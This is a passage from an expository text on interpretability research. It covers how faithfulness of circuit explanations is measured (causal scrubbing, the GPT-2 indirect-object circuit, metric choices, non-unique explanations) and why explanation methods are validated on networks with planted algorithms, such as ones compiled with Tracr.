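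The researcher must also guess which activations to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because a wrong guess can miss a causal structure that is in the network. Letting an optimizer search for the activations risks finding a structure that isn't there, since a flexible enough search can reach perfect IIA even on a random network.

IIA usually tests one variable at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a post from 2022, proposes a test of the whole explanation at once. It starts from the idea that an explanation implies which activations are interchangeable. If a component only registers whether a token is an x, then its activation on one x should be as good as its activation on any other. The test has four steps:

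1. Write the explanation as a small graph and match each of its nodes with a component of the network.
2. Pick an input and start at the output. For each component that the explanation calls important, draw another input at random on which the claimed variable has the same value.
3. Do the same for the components that feed into that one, and so on back to the tokens. Wherever the explanation calls a component unimportant, use its activation on any random input.
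4. Run the network with all these replacements and see how much of its performance survives.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The score runs from 0%, the network's loss when the labels are shuffled, to 100%, its normal loss. The explanation named three important heads and described how they work. It recovered 88% of the performance when it included the details of two heads, 84% when it included those of the third instead, and 72% when it included all of them. A more specific explanation requires more replacements, often stacked several layers deep, so any mistake in it has more chances to lower the score. Comparing explanations by this score alone therefore favours vaguer ones.

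The method helped Redwood Research revise an explanation of *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns: if B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A. A simple account of these heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of the performance. A revised account that allowed information to flow along several more paths recovered 86%.

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two variables that always go together in the data, as Redwood Research acknowledges. In the fraction task, for example, every input with two x's at position 4 has a count of 2 and an average of 1/2, so the explanations "this is a count" and "this is an average" permit the same replacements and would both score 100%. An explanation can also score too well by ignoring components that work against the behaviour.

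Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later commented that he still considers this by far the most reasonable measure. He thinks its main contribution is making explanations look bad, which in his opinion they deserve. Redwood Research gave up interpretability a few months after the post, and Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. Another commenter replied that an explanation of small networks for modular arithmetic did quite well under the same kind of test.

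### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues proposed completeness and minimality to check a circuit they had found in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards. The circuit became the most studied in any language model. Its task is the one from Mahale's experiment, *indirect object identification* (IOI). The sentence names Mary once and John twice, and the model should complete it with "Mary".

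According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has already appeared. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) use this information to make later heads attend less to "John". *Name mover heads* then copy the name they attend to, which is now "Mary". Four further classes include heads that make the right answer less likely and backups that copy the name only when the regular name movers are removed. The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, each only at certain positions, which amounts to 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

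Some of the evidence for an explanation comes from testing its individual steps. To check that name mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a name. That name was among its top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared to less than 20% for an average head.

The circuit's scores were mixed:

- **Faithfulness.** The full model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, or 87%. This percentage doesn't subtract a fully ablated baseline. All the MLPs also kept running, and the model can't do the task without them.
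- **Completeness.** Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search for bad subsets found one where circuit and model differed by 3.09, almost as much as the model's entire logit difference.
- **Minimality.** Every part made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$, which is a low bar.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit with about half as many heads as the one they proposed. It left out the backup heads and the heads that make the right answer less likely. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the proposed circuit's, so faithfulness alone would favor the less complete explanation.

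They also tested the prediction that if the model detects the repeated name, repeating *both* names should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but it doesn't show that these particular heads detect it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

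Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong. The model answered 79.7% of prompts correctly in that paper's run, and a faithful circuit should reproduce its errors on the rest. Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to the circuit and got results that Shlegeris called "mediocre". The circuit is also less useful now for testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because it is so well known that an agent may remember it instead of discovering it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 recites the main classes of heads, though it credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

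### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how much the 87% depended on how Wang and colleagues had measured it. They list six choices that define an ablation: how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; which values to substitute; which token positions to ablate; whether to destroy the signal or restore it; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

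Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes, replaced them with averages, and treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues changed these settings and other details of the measurement, and the score moved each time:

| Change | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
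| Ablate at all token positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than with the subject second |
| Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

With edges and separate token positions, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because these settings most closely match what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

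Two prompts are enough to illustrate the last row of the table. Suppose the model's logit differences are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average. If we calculate recovery for each prompt first, we get 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. The first method gives a perfect score even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. The real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

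Even when the algorithm is known, the correct circuit is undefined until someone chooses the ablation. Miller and colleagues examined the compiled transformer for the fraction-of-x task, in which one edge runs directly from the input to the attention head. The head uses only the position of each token from this edge. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling the edge changes nothing, and the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Setting the edge to zero destroys the positions, so under that ablation the edge is part of the circuit.

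This seems to reflect a difference in what the measures test more than a flaw in them. An IOI circuit tested with zero ablation has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while one tested with averages taken over similar sentences only has to pick the right name. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to decide which task they mean and to test a circuit as they describe it, edge by edge if it consists of edges and at particular positions if it specifies them. In Mahale's later experiment on the same task, the settings changed which circuit was found, which suggests that the choice also matters during the search.

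### Choosing between measures

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a general way to handle such disagreements. They cover explanations that score or select the parts of an input that mattered for one prediction. For such an explanation $e$ of the model's output on input $x$, they write a measure of faithfulness as

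$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big].$$

Here $\nu$ determines which comparisons $\omega$ to make, $\ell$ quantifies how well the model's score $s$ in each comparison fits the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the resulting values, usually by averaging. Two measures can give different results if they differ in any of the three.

To measure *sufficiency*, we keep only the words that the explanation selects and check that the model still makes the same prediction. For *comprehensiveness*, we delete those words and check that the prediction changes. If a film review contains both "great" and "superb", and either word is enough for a positive verdict, an explanation that selects only "great" scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

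They argue that the word "faithful" does not determine these choices, so one has to justify them by what the explanation claims and what people need it for. Their case study is the notice of principal reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. The legal setting justifies some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure and leaves others unresolved.

The framework doesn't cover circuits, because it compares inputs while keeping the model fixed, whereas ablation changes the model. But the three choices carry over quite naturally. The prompts and the ablation determine the comparisons, the logit difference or KL divergence measures each one, and the order in which we average and take percentages determines how we combine them.

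The circuit score is a sensible first measure for a claim that certain components are enough for a behaviour. It takes little compute, and it allows comparisons between circuits as long as everyone uses the same ablation. KL divergence is better when the network makes mistakes or when no single answer is right. Completeness is worth the effort of testing if the network may have backup components, and minimality discourages researchers from raising the score by adding more components.

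Testing a claim about a network's steps requires a measure that intervenes on those steps. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) suits explanations that name intermediate values, and it can distinguish averaging from counting if values are swapped between positions. Causal scrubbing has the advantage of testing all parts of an explanation together, including the claim that everything outside it is unimportant. Compact proofs are even stricter and use an explanation to derive a guaranteed bound on the network's performance.

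## Why checking a method calls for networks whose algorithm is known

Anyone who uses a measure of faithfulness assumes that true explanations score better on it than false ones, which isn't always the case. Badly chosen swaps produced an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% for the false explanation that the averaging network counts. We could tell that the score was misleading only because we already knew the network's algorithm. This is a reason to test explanation methods in general on networks whose algorithm is known.

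### The argument

1. A test of explanations is valid only if true explanations tend to pass it and false ones tend to fail.
2. To show that a test is valid, someone has to run it on explanations that she already knows to be true or false.
3. Nobody knows the algorithm of an ordinary trained network, so nobody can sort its explanations into true and false beforehand.
4. Circuits that researchers found by hand can't serve as the answer key, because the researchers checked them with the same kinds of test.
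5. Validating a test or an explanation method therefore requires networks whose algorithm is known because somebody put it there.

When nobody knows what program a transformer has learned, it is unclear whether an interpretation of it has succeeded. Lindner and colleagues gave this as one reason for building Tracr. The same problem motivated InterpBench, a collection of transformers with planted circuits, and Sharkey and colleagues discuss it in their survey of the field's open problems.

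The first two steps matter because a researcher can't work out how many of the explanations that pass a test are false unless she knows which explanations are true. Suppose she has 100 explanations, of which 10 are true, and the test passes 9 of the true ones and 27 of the 90 false ones. Although the test is right about most explanations of each kind, three quarters of those it passes are false.

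Step 4 rules out checking a method against a published circuit. Suppose a search method returns 13 of the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI). The method has missed half the heads in the published circuit, but that circuit got only mixed scores on their own tests. The comparison therefore shows how far the search method agrees with the procedure that produced the circuit, and both may make the same mistake.

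### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists also can't check their explanations against a known algorithm, because nobody knows the brain's algorithms, and their tools for analysing recordings return some result for almost any data. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, 2017) used a simulated microprocessor as a test case. Engineers know how the chip works because they designed it. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, cites that paper as a reason for concern about the field's methods, but proposes artificial neural networks as a better testing ground. They have more in common with brains than a chip does, and experimenters can record and change every unit, so nobody can blame a failed explanation on unrecorded activity.

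Some popular tools have already done badly on artificial networks. Leavitt and Morcos found that the selectivity of single neurons matters much less in these networks than expected, although neuroscientists had long used it as a guide to what a brain region does. Lindsay also cites Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), who showed that a common way of comparing representations in recurrent networks is sensitive to properties unrelated to the networks' function.

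Lindsay has in mind networks that learned their weights, so researchers know the task but not the algorithm. She considers this an advantage. A researcher who knows the right answer may steer an analysis towards it and then credit the tool with finding it. People also tend to design test cases around the simple mechanisms they expect, and methods developed on such cases may miss the unfamiliar mechanisms that training produces. Lindsay therefore thinks that revealing a mechanism nobody had thought of would be much stronger evidence that a tool works.

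The standard remedy for steering is to hide the answer from the person running the method until she has handed in her explanation. The concern about simple mechanisms is harder to remove, and it limits what we can conclude when a method succeeds on a planted algorithm. Failure still counts against the method, because one that can't find a simple mechanism is unlikely to find a strange one.

### Many explanations with perfect scores

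Step 2 of the argument is slightly too strong. If two contradictory explanations both pass a test, the test has passed at least one false explanation, and we can tell this without knowing which one is false. The best evidence that current tests can't be trusted comes from such contradictions.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether mechanistic explanations are *identifiable*, meaning that only one explanation satisfies the criteria. The experiments used networks small enough for a computer to list and test every candidate explanation. Each network learned simple logic gates, such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The experimenters knew the task but not the algorithm each network used to perform it. An explanation had to specify which simpler gates the network combined and where it computed them.

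They counted two explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms for the same behaviour, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They looked for several kinds of ambiguity:

- **Circuits.** They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that computed XOR without error.
- **Readings of a circuit.** For each of these circuits, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every gate that fitted a neuron's activations.
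- **Algorithms.** They took formulas that compute XOR and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate gates, with an IIA of 1.
- **Locations.** For each of these algorithms, they counted the different sets of neurons and activation ranges that worked.

A made-up network with two hidden neurons, P and Q, shows how one circuit can be interpreted in several ways. The network outputs 1 if P − 2Q is above 0.3.

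| Input | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| P − 2Q | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we count only P's value of 0 as "off", P is an OR gate, which is on when at least one input is 1. If we also count its value of 1 as "off", P is an AND gate, which is on only when both inputs are 1. Q can be read in the same two ways. Since XOR means "OR but not AND", we can say that P computes OR and Q computes AND, or the reverse, and both explanations fit every activation and every answer.

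An interchange intervention shows that P computes OR. We run the network on 0, 1 but give P the value it has on 1, 1. Now P − 2Q is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so the network answers 1. We expect this answer if P computes OR, because OR is on and AND is off. If P computed AND, both gates would now be on and the answer should be 0.

In the trained networks, interchange interventions didn't settle it. These are the results for one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each:

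| What the experimenters varied | Criterion | Number that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | No errors on XOR | 85 |
| Reading of a circuit | Consistent with all activations | About 536 per circuit |
| Algorithm | IIA of 1 | Both of the two they tried |
| Location of an algorithm | IIA of 1 | 159 in total for the two algorithms |

That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. The experimenters repeated the search on many networks. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of locations from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one location with an IIA of 1, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

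The raw counts overstate the disagreement, because a working circuit usually still works with a superfluous connection added, and the two versions count as different circuits. Requiring circuits to be minimal would remove many of them. But the paper reports that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one. Two algorithms with perfect IIA are also a more serious problem than two circuits that differ in one connection.

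Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason a network can have so many explanations. When a network of fixed size had to learn several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, and beyond that it didn't change significantly. Language models might therefore have fewer explanations, since they have a great deal to learn. But size alone didn't help in a larger network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 working circuits. The experimenters couldn't list the circuits in the earlier layers, but any that work there could be combined with each of the 3,209.

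### Alternative explanations in language models

Nobody can test every candidate in a pre-trained language model, but it is possible to test every part of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. A 32-billion-parameter model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether the effect requires removing all 18 neurons or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

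Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model.

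In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. This happened mostly when the model was initially less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data. The study is a small pilot by one researcher and covers only the 12 neurons selected for each question. Still, it shows that four neurons can be enough to change the answer without being *the* mechanism, since a separate set can be enough too. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, all of them faithful and sparse.

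Different circuits don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence like A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, and should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC, the automatic circuit-finding method, three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each of the 75 resulting circuits did better than 100 random circuits of the same size.

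Most of the variation between circuits came from the search itself. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The circuits still looked specialized, because those for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands.

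Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as the condition they came from. If they did something special for rare words, they should have helped much more with rare words than with common ones. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped activations between bands and found no sign that the model processed them differently.

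A common shortcut in evaluation would have hidden much of this. Many researchers keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them. Doing this raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the edges ACDC selected.

Finding no difference in function is informative only if the tests could have detected one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorized answer. Direct ablations had confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those six the tests found differences in both structure and function. The models had learned their own algorithms, so the experimenters had not fully specified the answer in advance, but they knew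 enough about the difference to check whether their tests could detect it. They note that they can't rule out very small effects, or specialization at particular token positions or in features within a component.

### When two explanations count as the same

If different circuits can implement the same mechanism, we need to know when two explanations actually disagree. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. Nobody can examine every network, so they estimate equivalence from samples, without needing to know what the interpretations are.

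They first create variants of each of two models by changing only components that have no causal effect on the behaviour. Each variant should therefore keep the original's algorithm. Next, they compare activations by checking how well a linear map turns one network's activations into another's. If the two models use different algorithms, variants of the same model should resemble each other more than they resemble variants of the other model. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons in which this is so. The score, which they call *congruity*, is then

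$$1 - |2p - 1|.$$

If $p$ is 1/2, it makes no difference which model a variant came from, and the congruity is 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, $p$ is 1 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked this score on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct order, and two detect duplicates by counting. They turned each program into a transformer and produced 100 variants that were meant to keep its algorithm. Congruity was high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

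Sun and Toneva also applied the score to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with published findings that the families use different circuits. This is weaker evidence because they used the published circuits both to decide which components they could safely change and to judge the result, so any mistake in those circuits would affect both steps.

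The intermediate value of 0.43 reflects an ambiguity in what counts as the same algorithm. The four sorting programs are the same algorithm if we describe them only as "sort, then compare", but different algorithms if we also describe how each program carries out these steps. Sun and Toneva therefore define equivalence only for a chosen level of abstraction. An answer key for a testbed also needs a chosen level, because knowing that "the network sorts the list" isn't enough to tell whether a more detailed explanation is right.

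### Whether the planted algorithm is the only true one

An algorithm planted in a network might be just one of many explanations that pass every test. If so, it seems arbitrary to treat it as the only correct one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a network's *ur-explanation* as the ideal explanation of its behaviour on a given set of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. They consider the ur-explanation unique, and an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches it. They connect this view with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least approximately true. By analogy, if an explanation of a network keeps making correct predictions, it probably describes something real inside the network.

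This kind of reasoning supports the claim that there is something to find, but it doesn't seem to help choose between two equally successful explanations, as in the XOR networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that physics also has equally successful explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics start from different quantities but predict the same experimental results.

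Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on what people want it for. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and they add that one must also choose how to measure precision. So even if there is only one ur-explanation, it may have many good simplifications.

A testbed can work even if its networks have more than one true description. Someone who writes a transformer's weights so that it averages knows that "it averages" is a true description. If a method's explanation is that the network counts, an interchange intervention can show that this is false. An explanation might instead describe the averaging in more detail than the answer key does, or include one more edge in the circuit because the method used a different ablation. Such explanations differ from the key without contradicting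 it, so scoring should penalize only contradictions.

### Validation without a planted answer

Several researchers think that explanations can be validated in networks whose algorithm nobody knows. Compact proofs, for example, don't require knowing the algorithm in advance or trusting any particular test. But they guarantee only a bound on the network's performance, and two different explanations could each yield a valid bound.

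A more common proposal is to rely on successful predictions. Lindsay grades the result of an analysis on four levels:

1. The analysis gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
2. It gives an intuition too vague to act on.
3. It suggests a specific new experiment.
4. The experiment confirms what the analysis suggested.

Lindsay's example is a network that classifies images of handwritten digits with various kinds of noise added. An analysis might separate the network's activity into patterns that reflect the digit and patterns that reflect the noise. If that separation is right, removing the noise patterns should improve classification, which the experimenter can test. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the networks and analyses in advance and to report every outcome.

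This is sound practice, but a false explanation can also make correct predictions. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a small model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Someone might conclude that the selected neurons help to recall capitals, and predict that zeroing them will also reduce this preference on new questions about capitals. The preference did fall, by 24%, on ten new questions.

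Yavuz then replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with their values from other capital questions, and almost nothing changed. The neurons have nearly the same activations whatever the question, so the model depends on a roughly constant signal from them. He found no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital. The prediction had been correct, but it also follows from the constant-signal hypothesis.

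Predictions also can't show what a method misses. If a method finds no mechanism in an ordinary trained network, we don't know whether it overlooked one or there was none to find. Testing the method on a network with a planted mechanism removes this ambiguity, because we know there is one to find.

The pragmatic view is that an explanation doesn't need to be uniquely true as long as it helps people predict and control the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* takes this view seriously and illustrates it with a recent dispute. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that some interventions work by activating pathways that are normally dormant, so the resulting explanation misdescribes the network. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, among other things, that explanations found by their own method still let people predict and manipulate the model. On the pragmatic view, the disagreement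 disappears once both sides state what they want an explanation for.

That seems right for someone who only wants to steer a model in situations like those she has tested, since her intervention works even if it acts through a dormant pathway. But she should claim only that the intervention has this effect, not that she has found how the network produces its normal behaviour. Her success also gives less assurance in untested situations, where the network may be using the pathway that her explanation left out.

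Step 5 of the argument is therefore too strong as a rule for individual explanations. Bold predictions and well-chosen controls can support an explanation of a network that nobody designed. The case for using networks with known algorithms is stronger when testing an explanation *method*, because measuring its error rate requires knowing which of its answers were wrong and which mechanisms it should have found.

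Testing a method on a network whose algorithm is known is most informative when the method gets the answer wrong. If a method reports counting in a network built to average, and an experiment confirms that the network doesn't count, anyone who wants to use the method on a language model has to explain why it would do better there. A correct answer is much weaker evidence. A method that fails on 14% of networks with planted algorithms would still get 20 out of 20 right about 5% of the time, so a perfect record on 20 networks can't rule out a failure rate of that size. We also can't use that record to estimate the failure rate on networks that may have learned redundant or unfamiliar mechanisms, because it covers only the kinds of network that somebody planted.

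## How to build a network whose algorithm is known

To plant an algorithm in a network, the builder can write the weights directly, or train the network with a penalty for internal steps that depart from the algorithm. Writing the weights gives more certainty about which algorithm the network runs, but training produces more realistic networks. Training only on data designed around the algorithm isn't reliable, because it rewards right answers, and a network can often reach those in other ways.

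### Designing only the data

*Feature attribution* methods score the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, by how much they influenced a network's output. Researchers have tested these methods on artificial images in which certain objects determined the correct label. A method did well if it highlighted those objects, which assumes that a network with perfect accuracy uses all of them.

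Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that this assumption can fail. They trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network learned to classify both images correctly. It still did so when shown only the objects at the edges, but when shown only the central objects, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. A method that correctly highlighted only the edge objects would have scored lower for missing the central ones.

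This is an extreme case, because either object alone was enough to identify the class. More varied data could remove this shortcut, but the designer would have to anticipate every shortcut. Even perfect data can't determine the algorithm. In the fraction task, averaging and counting both give the right answer on every input, so no dataset would force a network to average instead of count.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network looks at an image with several coloured patches and reports which colour covers the most pixels. It detects each colour and then counts. The detectors consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole number $x$, the expression

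$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

equals 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 if it isn't. Combining two of these gives a detector for a single number $N$:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

For $N = 5$, the subtraction is 0 − 0 when $x$ is 4, 1 − 0 when $x$ is 5, and 1 − 1 when $x$ is 6, so the detector responds only to 5. A pixel's colour consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. To detect the orange (255, 127, 0), the network adds the outputs of three number detectors, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three numbers match.

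Each pixel of a patch adds exactly one to the count for its colour, so a correct attribution must treat every patch pixel as equally important. One of these networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Zhang and colleagues also made the networks behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, as trained networks can. Extra channels switch on when a pixel has a colour outside the design, and random connections let these channels disturb the count. Researchers can therefore use the networks to study tests that delete or replace pixels, which may produce images unlike any in a network's training data.

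### Compiling a program into weights

Setting weights by hand takes new design work for every task. A compiler can do most of this work for transformers, given a program in a suitable language. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, RASP, whose operations roughly correspond to what a transformer's components can do.

A RASP program works with *sequence operations*, functions that take in a sequence and return another of the same length. Two of them are built in. `tokens` returns the input itself, and `indices` returns the positions, counting from 0. There are two main ways to build new ones:

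- An *elementwise* operation treats each position separately, as an MLP does. For "hello", `3 * indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.
- A *select-aggregate* operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` compares every position with every other and returns a *selector*, a grid of ones and zeros that records which positions each position reads from. `aggregate` then averages the values at the selected positions.

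To reverse a word, for example, the selector pairs each position with the one equally far from the other end, and `aggregate` copies the letter from there. Another function, `selector_width`, counts how many positions a selector picks out.

The program for the fraction task takes three lines. With the variables renamed for clarity, it reads:

```
marker   = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
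fraction = aggregate(so_far, marker)
```

For x a c x, the marker is 1, 0, 0, 1, and the selector is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row belongs to one position. The third row picks the first three markers, 1, 0 and 0, whose average is 1/3.

Tracr, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues, turns a program like this into weights in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with an arrow wherever one operation uses the result of another. In the example, the tokens lead to the marker, and the marker and the positions lead to the fraction.
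2. It works out which values each variable can take. This is possible because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length of the input. The marker can only be 0 or 1, and with up to four tokens the fraction has seven possible values.
3. It translates each operation into a component, using a library of hand-designed parts. The marker becomes an MLP, and the select-aggregate operation becomes an attention head.
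4. It assigns the components to layers, so that each one comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables, and reserves them through the whole network.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The user also has to specify how the network should represent each variable. A *numerical* variable is a number stored in one dimension. A *categorical* variable has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others.

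The compiled fraction network has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including one for each possible token, one for each position and one that always contains 1. The other two hold the marker and the fraction. The network has two attention layers and two MLP layers, but only the first MLP and the second attention layer do anything. The other two exist because the architecture alternates between attention and MLP layers, starting with attention.

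The working head has to spread its attention equally over the positions that the selector picks. An attention head gives each position a score and then makes the position's weight proportional to $e$ raised to that score. Tracr starts with a score of 1 for selected positions, 0 for other positions and 1/2 for the special token at the start of the sequence, then multiplies all the scores by 100. At position 3 of x a c x, each selected position therefore gets a weight of

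$$\frac{e^{100}}{3e^{100} + e^{50} + e^{0}} \approx \frac{1}{3}.$$

The start token's weight is smaller than $10^{-22}$ unless a selector picks nothing, in which case the start token has the highest score and receives almost all the attention.

With Tracr, the main work is writing the programs. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) describes a set of 121 compiled transformers, built from RASP programs that language models helped to write. The language models had more trouble with harder programs. Their prompt included examples of RASP and advice not to use `aggregate` with selectors that pick more than one position per row. The likely reason is that a compiled head can average numbers, but it can copy a category, such as a letter, only if it reads from one position at a time.

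### What compiled networks lack

A compiled network carries out its program by construction, but it is very different from a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero. Every variable has its own dimensions, so a researcher who knows the labels can read the algorithm off the residual stream. Trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. Compiled networks also leave out *layer normalisation*, which rescales the input each component takes from the residual stream.

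RASP also limits what a compiled network can do. Its selectors either pick a position or don't, while a trained head can give different weights to different positions. A RASP program returns a definite answer, whereas many components of a language model only make some next words a little more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues warn that an explanation method might work only because compiled networks are tidy, so they treat success on them as a minimum requirement. They add that a method could fail on compiled networks because it relies on properties that only trained ones have.

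They tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They froze the compiled weights and trained one new matrix that translates between the original $D$ dimensions and a smaller number. All components read and write through this matrix. The training objective was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \big(h_i - \hat{h}_i\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ measures how far the compressed network's answers are from the original's, and $h_i$ and $\hat{h}_i$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in the original and the compressed network. The second term is there to keep the algorithm the same.

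The fraction network worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Lindner and colleagues looked more closely at a version with 8. The marker, the fraction and the input dimension for the token x stayed mostly separate, although the marker and the x dimension overlapped somewhat, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. The compressed network dropped the dimensions for the other letters, which the task doesn't need, and packed the positions into shared dimensions. This is a kind of superposition in a network whose variables are all known.

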